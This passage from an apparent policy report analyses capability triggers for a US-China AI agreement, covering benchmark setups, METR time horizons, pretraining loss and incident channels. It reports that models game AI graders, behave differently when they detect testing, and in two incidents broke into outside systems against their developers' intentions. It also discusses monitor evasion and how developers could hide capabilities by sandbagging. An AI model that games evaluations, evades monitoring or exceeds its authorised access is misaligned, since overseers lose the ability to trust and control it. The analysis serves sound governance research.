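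Secrecy is another obstacle. Karnofsky proposes testing for advanced cyber abilities by having specialists use the model to attempt attacks on consenting partners that are as difficult as those of the best intelligence services. A government that helped a rival design such a test would reveal what its own hackers find difficult.

### How testers produce a score

A score depends on the tasks, the software around the model, how hard testers try to get its best performance, and the marking method. For example, ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another in November 2026 (Faisal, 2026).

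ARC Prize's standard setup is the same for every company's models. From one move to the next, a model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Faisal's figures, together with ARC Prize's own list of results, give these scores:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
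| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model scores highest with the adapted setup, and Anthropic's scores highest with the standard one. If a treaty had set a trigger at 75% without naming a setup, either one or all three of these models would have crossed it, depending on which setup was used.

OpenAI had already challenged the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argues that its models normally keep their reasoning between steps, in training and in its products, so a test that discards the reasoning does not measure what customers use. When OpenAI restored the reasoning and turned on summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI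 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

ARC Prize has a good case if the aim is to rank companies, but OpenAI's argument is stronger for an escalation trigger, because an attacker would use whatever software got the most out of the model. A model's score is then never final, since better software can raise it. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how a software team later raised the score to 99.95% without changing the model. A state could therefore honestly declare a model below the trigger on its release date, and outsiders could push it over the trigger months later.

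Scores also depend on reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the September 2026 version at six effort levels. With the standard setup, the score was 62.7% at the highest level, 17.5% at the low level and 35.2% with no reasoning. The best run cost about $26,000 and the run without reasoning almost $50,000, so testers could not assume that the most expensive run was the best. The developer usually knows most about how to get a high score. OpenAI wanted a high score, but a developer whose score would bring in foreign inspectors would want a low one and could defend a poor setup as neutral.

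Test scores are also easy to misread. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people needed. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set. Open-ended work has no such count of actions, and testers often use another AI model to mark it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Models can also often tell that they are being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

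Finally, the choice of tasks can change how far apart the two countries appear. In ARC Prize's results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the Chinese company's smaller models, scored 78.1% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test in October, against 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 5.8%, against 100%. A trigger based on the gap between the countries could fire on one test and be far from firing on the other.

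### How quickly models overtake a fixed level

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's best score with the standard setup rose from 7.8% in early July to 62.7% at the start of September. Negotiators who chose a 50% trigger in July would probably have expected it to last for years, but a model would have crossed it within eight weeks.

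Scores tend to jump like this because a test's tasks are often similarly difficult. While all of them are too hard, the score stays near zero and reveals little about how close a model is to solving them. Once a model can solve some, it can soon solve most, and near 100% the score no longer tracks improvement. Setting the trigger at 5% would give an earlier warning, but on a test of 50 problems, two or three correct answers would be enough to reach it, and those could be luck.

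ARC Prize plans to release a new test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. A treaty that named a particular test would need to replace it perhaps every year, and a state that expected the new test to put it at a disadvantage would have a reason to delay the change.

### METR's time horizon

Testers can avoid some of this trouble by using a scale with no upper limit. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's method assumes roughly this relation between a task's length *t*, the model's horizon *h* and its chance of success:

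P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The constant β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, the model has a one in three chance of completing a 24-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months, the rate in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a treaty that required 80% reliability instead of 50% would trigger eight months later.

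Even specialists with the best data can badly misjudge how long it will take for a capability trigger to be met. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she considered that much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. If horizons continued to double every four months, the longest would reach about 57 hours by November.

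The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At the four-month rate, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. If the trigger had been 24 hours, Washington and Beijing could have argued for a year over whether this model had crossed it, even if both used the data properly.

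*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task times used to calculate METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and estimates the time where nobody did. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that the parties might do better to agree on a rate of growth than on a number of hours. However, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

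Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

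METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Longer tasks keep the scale useful for longer, but testers have to either pay skilled people for weeks of work or guess how long the work would take them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

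The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests so that some are always neither too easy nor too hard for the newest models. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month. A year earlier, the best score in Epoch AI's data was 154, by Gemini 3 Pro. The best score rose by 20 points in that year, after rising by about 12 points in the previous 11 months. If the danger began 10 points above a trigger, the parties would have had about nine months of warning at the earlier pace and six months at the later one.

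Like a time horizon, an index value comes with a margin of error, and the margin can be widest for the models that a rival cares about most. Epoch scored Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 145.3 in September 2025, with an interval from 139.5 to 152.5. If the trigger had been 150, American officials could have pointed to the top of the interval to argue that the model had crossed it, and Chinese officials to the middle to argue that it had not. A model's score can also change when Epoch adds a test, even though the model is the same.

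The index has a deeper problem as a trigger, because 174 points do not correspond to any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including this index and METR's time horizon, and that all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies can train models very effectively on these subjects because a computer can check the answers. On the fourth measure, where models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, Epoch found no acceleration. A model's score could therefore rise a lot without the model getting better at advising someone planning a poisoning, and specialised training could improve that ability without changing the score.

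### What a rival can test

How well a rival can observe a capability depends on how the developer releases the model. When a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough chips can run the model privately and repeat the tests. They can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which lets them measure abilities that the refusals would hide. Many leading Chinese models are open in this way, while the strongest American ones are closed. The US government can therefore test much of what China releases without asking, but the Chinese government cannot test the strongest American models in the same way.

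Outsiders can test a closed model only through the company's interface. The company sees their questions, can block their accounts and can change the model between runs. Its filters also stop the model from doing the tasks that matter most for weapons, so an outsider may measure the filters instead of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, although Chinese testers can often get access through other countries.

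In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI concluded that the Chinese models were behind on performance and security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

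Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. The measurements may well be right, since others can download the same models and check them. But a department that promotes American technology tested a foreign competitor and advertised the result. China would be unlikely to accept that department's finding that a Chinese model had crossed a trigger, and Washington would be equally suspicious of a finding from a Chinese agency.

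Chinese researchers also run capability evaluations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published an assessment of Chinese and American models against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that no model should cross. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. Testers in the two countries already use similar ideas, though their tasks and thresholds differ.

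In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint exercise of an international network of such institutes. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. China does not belong to the network, but its testers could run a similar exercise with CAISI on one open model from each country. Neither government would have to reveal a secret model, and both would learn how much their testers' scores differ before relying on them. Bessent's plan to share testing methods could begin with this exercise.

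### Models that nobody outside has seen

A rival can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent, and the most dangerous models may be unreleased. A model can cause trouble during training and testing, as when an OpenAI model entered the Australian Medicare service during an internal exercise in June 2026.

A trigger that relies on public models starts late because outsiders can't test a model until it is released. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gains a dangerous ability nine months before it does serious harm. The company uses it internally for five months before release, outsiders take one month to test it, the dispute over the results lasts two months, and the new obligations take three months to take effect. The obligations would then begin two months after the harm. If the company never releases the model, outsiders will not detect the ability, and a trigger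 that applies only to released models gives developers another reason to keep their best work secret.

Developers could test models during training and before internal use, and report the results to both governments. Testers from a neutral country or a joint team could repeat some of the tests on the company's own machines, so the model never leaves the building. This would be intrusive, but less so than handing over the weights. Each government would also learn from the reports how its best model compared with the other's. The leading state might then fear a theft attempt, and the lagging state might decide to race harder.

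### AI that speeds up AI research

Karnofsky's last tripwire is a model that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress by any means, compared with 2022–2024. It matters for every other indicator because faster research shortens their lead times.

Karnofsky suggests testing for the first half of this definition with tasks taken from the daily work of AI researchers and engineers, but some of that work takes months to judge. Testers could instead ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers have found but not published. Such a test would work only until the answer got into the training data, so a treaty would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries, which companies would be very reluctant to share with a rival.

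METR has found weaknesses in models' research judgement. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Both findings can be true because AI can do most of the coding and experiments while people still choose what to try. Karnofsky's tripwire has two conditions, however, and meeting either is enough. By these results, AI had not met the first, and whether it had met the second depends on whether a doubling is "dramatic".

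A rival could look for acceleration from outside by following a public index, but it would struggle to establish the cause. In Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. A trigger set at double the earlier pace would have nearly fired because people had found a better way to train models.

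Company records could show much more clearly what caused a speed-up in AI research. They would show how much of the research AI agents carry out, how long projects take and how often people have to correct the results. A rival that receives only a redacted report learns the estimated speed-up but cannot check it, and the redacted parts are probably the ones that would persuade it. Before AI agents do most of the research, the two governments would therefore have to agree on which records a joint team may read. After that, there may be too little time to negotiate access.

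## Pretraining loss as a shared measure

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. Companies have usually kept it secret, but OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December. The two companies disagree about whether developers should use loss to set limits.

### How testers calculate it

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Testers show the model "I really like" and note the probability it gives to "chocolate". They repeat this for each token in the sample and average the negative logarithms:

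L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. *L* is the loss, also known as log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^L. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has the same average loss.

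The model must not have seen the sample in training, or it could have memorized the answers. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers, OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on its own internal code because public tests had leaked into training data. Testers also have to use the base model, the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). All the values come from one fixed sample of OpenAI's code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from about 40% for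 GPT-4o to about 48% for the unreleased model.

Learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it. Pachocki regards progress in compression as the main source of surprising new abilities, and thinks most other methods only harness it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

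Loss can also keep falling after test scores reach their ceiling, though it has a floor at an unknown level because no model can predict text perfectly. It falls when developers find more efficient methods, gains that training compute doesn't measure. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would have been below California's compute threshold.

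### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how analysts fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of about 4 to 10.

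The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026. The data fit this quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Anthropic's loss kept falling during those years, and METR finds Anthropic's later speed-up less clear than OpenAI's.

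The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index show no break at the same point. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers, who think models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Improving that skill could raise test scores while barely changing pretraining loss.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's curve, which falls from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model from November 2026. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but names three drawbacks to developers using it as a limit.

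The first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan supports this with models whose losses are almost equal but whose scores differ widely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
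| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A trigger at 0.88 would have fired for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which was 12 points more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a high loss is little evidence that it is weak. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pretraining could become less effective as companies turned to reasoning models.

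The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business. Customers buy the finished product and don't care about the base model's loss. A developer could change how the last phase of pretraining runs, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning might still produce an equally strong model. Making a finished model look weaker is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

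A developer could hide months of progress with a small distortion. If its model gave the right token a tenth of its proper probability in one case out of 20, its loss would rise by ln 10 / 20 ≈ 0.115, equal to almost nine months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

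The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. A flaw in one of the thousands of tasks used in that training can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through later training together. Their misbehaviour scores in automated tests fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The comparison is weak, as Kaplan partly admits, because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI instead worries about stronger base models, because they can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

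Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures on unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to admitting such evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

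### Two scales that do not match

GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be meaningfully compared, because each company tests on its own text and uses its own units. Only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared, and only roughly.

One difference is how the companies divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each one's negative log probabilities add up to 1,200. If the passage is 1,250 tokens for the first model and 1,800 for the second, their losses per token are 0.96 and 0.67. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. OpenAI also changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz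 passes on a concern that its published curve may not account for the change.

The choice of text is harder to settle, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than a model trained mostly on novels, even if neither is more capable overall. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) therefore uses test questions to compare models trained on different data, rather than their loss on one fixed sample.

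### What a limit on loss would leave free

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using text written after all of them had been trained and correcting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a linear equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date.

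At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly addresses the objection about the choice of sample.

If the estimate carries over to closed models, a cap on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress. A danger 10 points away would arrive after about 17 months instead of nine. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the estimate carries over. A cap would also give companies a reason to put more money and staff into later training, so progress under a cap could well be faster than he estimates. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce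 a superhuman AI researcher.

They still support a cap because it would buy some time. They mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap ended or a company broke it, capability could jump. Somebody could also steal the unused methods, which matters more between rival states than between companies in one country. An escalation trigger that required inspections rather than a halt would have less of this problem, because companies would have less reason to hold new methods back.

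### What two states would need

Pachocki addressed his proposal to developers. OpenAI could hardly give Chinese testers its private code, so to use the proposal, Washington and Beijing would first need a shared text that both keep hidden from developers. Larsen and colleagues expect that a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily, but the two governments would argue about how much of it should be Chinese, English or code. Each government could supply half, written after the models under test had finished training.

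The text would have to stay hidden because a developer trying to avoid a trigger would want a high loss, and would use a leaked sample to learn which kinds of text its model should predict badly. Ordinary tests are hidden for the opposite reason, since developers might train on the questions to raise their score.

The sample should also be large. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its own sample is small. If single-token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure), a sample of 100,000 tokens gives a 95% margin of about ±0.009. That margin equals three weeks of progress at the 2026 rate, and a larger sample would reduce it.

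The testers would also need access to the base model. Ivanov didn't need permission because the developers had published their base models, but the strongest American models are closed, and satellites can't measure their loss. A joint team could run the test on the company's own machines and take away only the average, since the probabilities for each token would help a rival copy the model. The average would still reveal who is ahead. Pachocki accepted this when he published OpenAI's figures, which makes it harder for the US government to argue that the average is too sensitive to share.

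The hardest requirement is proving that the tested model is the one in use. A laboratory could present last year's base model, or one it had deliberately made worse. Inspectors could not match the base model to the finished one just by comparing weights, because later training changes them. Instead, the laboratory could give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to the base model when pretraining ends, and they could re-run samples of the later training to check that the finished model descends from it. This requires the same trusted cluster as checking training logs, and no such cluster is ready yet for use between states. The check also would not detect a second model in another building.

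Measuring the loss therefore requires very little access if the company is honest, but detecting cheating requires a great deal. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal anything the company had hidden. Between rivals, this would expose the methods each most wants to protect. It might also fail to settle whether a company had cheated, because a company can have good technical reasons to train a model for something other than predicting the next token, and an accuser could call that cheating. Pachocki does not say who would rule on such a case.

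American and Chinese testers could also measure loss in the joint exercise on open models suggested earlier, starting from Ivanov's published code. Matching results would settle the disputes about tokens and units, but not those about deliberate distortion.

### How much warning loss gives

Testers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give an earlier signal than tests of a finished model. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, before it released Fable 5.2 at 0.237. Anyone who waited for the public model would have seen almost the same loss, but later.

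The warning is still short if progress continues at its 2026 pace. Suppose the danger begins at 0.68 on OpenAI's scale, the lower end of Pachocki's window, and negotiators set a treaty's trigger at 0.70. At the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in a month and a half. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take 11 months, so the lead time depends heavily on whether gw is right that the recent fall was mostly catching up. To get nine months of warning at the faster rate, negotiators would have to set the trigger near 0.80, which GPT-6.2 Astra has already passed.

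Governments could get more warning by requiring developers to declare a run's predicted final loss before starting it. Loss falls fairly smoothly as a training run grows, so developers can use small runs to predict roughly the final loss of a large one. The declaration would add the length of the run to both governments' warning time. For the largest runs, that is three to four months, according to outside estimates cited by gw. The total warning would then be about five months at the 2026 rate. Since new obligations would take three months to put into force, the two sides would have two months to settle any dispute.

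## Incident reports as triggers

An incident report describes something an AI system has already done, such as breaking into a computer network or helping somebody make a poison, whereas chip counts, training compute, test scores and pretraining loss help a government judge what a system might do. Two states could define certain kinds of incident in advance and promise to take on stricter obligations if one occurs.

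An incident trigger doesn't depend on a forecast. Governments that disagree about where AI is heading can still agree that a model shut down a hospital's computers, and ministers can understand the event without knowing how models are trained. Governments that have ignored years of warnings also act after incidents. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states had negotiated and adopted a treaty on reporting such accidents. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes how the two countries agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, after a summer of news about AI models breaking into computer systems. The news probably made agreement easier, although the two governments had already announced their dialogue in May.

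The drawback is that harm may have begun before the trigger fires. If the incident is itself the disaster, the lead time is zero. Incidents give useful warning only if small ones tend to come before large ones. Suppose that severe incidents happen *s* times a year and minor ones *m* times, and that a share *r* of the minor ones reaches the other government. If incidents are independent and their rates are steady, the chance that a severe incident comes before the first reported minor one is

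P = s / (s + r × m)

If minor incidents are ten times as common as severe ones and states report every minor incident, there is a 9% chance that a severe incident will happen before the first report. If states report only one minor incident in five, the chance is 33%. If the parties wait for three reports, to rule out a fluke, the chance that a severe incident will happen first rises to 25% with full reporting and 70% with one in five reported.

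### What the US-China channel would carry

Washington proposed the channel at the New York talks on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent described the channel in a speech on 10 November. It would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

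The channel's staffing, its reporting threshold and the response to an alert are still undefined. Staffing is probably the easiest to settle. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and the foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. A later IAPS memo recommends a standard text template for alerts.

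The reporting threshold is harder to set. Elmgren and Koh would have states report discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would exclude slow problems and attacks attributed to a state. They would also keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. This makes it easier to set up, but an alert would not oblige anyone to act.

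An escalation trigger would need something closer to incident reporting, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes as formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes this from information sharing, which is continuous and often informal. Somebody would also have to act on the notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can define thresholds and follow up.

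### How an accident could look like an attack

A case in July 2026 gives some support to LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could misread a technical event as an attack. An OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IAPS calls it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. Hugging Face noticed the break-in but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to press reports quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. The same article cites the view of Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, that people would have treated the break-in as cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese.

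The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, because the American models it tried first refused to process the malicious code. An American or Chinese investigator who had only part of this evidence could easily have blamed the wrong country.

American and Chinese specialists warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports.

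Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two countries announced a presidential telephone link in 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Officials must arrange calls on the defence line 48 hours ahead. This is one reason Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies and routine messages that keep the channel in use.

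The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1987, are a better model because they exchange short formatted messages around the clock. But Al-Sayed points out that each government used them to report its own actions. Private companies build the leading AI models and American regulation of them is light, so Washington can't send an alert about an incident its companies haven't reported to it. Some of the break-ins of 2026 became known only because the company responsible reported them.

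A rival state may not believe even a prompt alert. A government that had ordered a cyber attack could blame a runaway model, and the victim would have no quick way to check. Excluding attacks by states from the trigger does not solve this, because in the first hours nobody may know whether a state was behind the event.

### The Arcadia framework

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, May 2026) proposes eight steps for deciding which incidents other countries need to hear about. The steps lead to one of three results: "escalate", which calls for international coordination; "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering support; or "discard". Gomez led the work at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, in collaboration with The Future Society.

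The first step is to check whether AI helped cause the event, and how certain that is. The second is to drop events that existing rules put out of scope, such as military uses. The third is to escalate any event on a short list before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone copies a model's weights out of the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the model. The company that sees such an event usually can't see the harm that follows elsewhere, so waiting for proof could use up the time to act.

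For other events, assessors look for earlier incidents with the same root cause within a set period. If they find any, they judge the group as a whole. They then identify the kind of harm and rate it on a five-level scale, on which level 4 is severe and level 5 catastrophic. In the sixth step, they decide whether containing the event requires several countries to work together. An event that reaches level 4 and needs this coordination is marked "escalate". The last two steps cover permanent damage with effects in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness other developers or countries may share. A near miss is marked "alert" even if nobody was harmed.

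In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied the steps to ten incidents. They classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. It worked less well for harms that accumulate. In one case, users of the Grok chatbot made about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour at the peak, each a moderate harm individually. The pattern step allowed assessors to judge the images together and escalate. But even as a group, the images scored only level 3 in each category of harm under numerical definitions, so the decision to escalate still depended on judgement.

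The researchers chose the cases and applied their own framework, so the test provides little evidence of how two hostile assessors would use it. The scope filter is also a poor fit for rivals. The American and Chinese specialists most fear an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, but the filter might class that incident as military and exclude it at the second step.

### The Medicare incident, step by step

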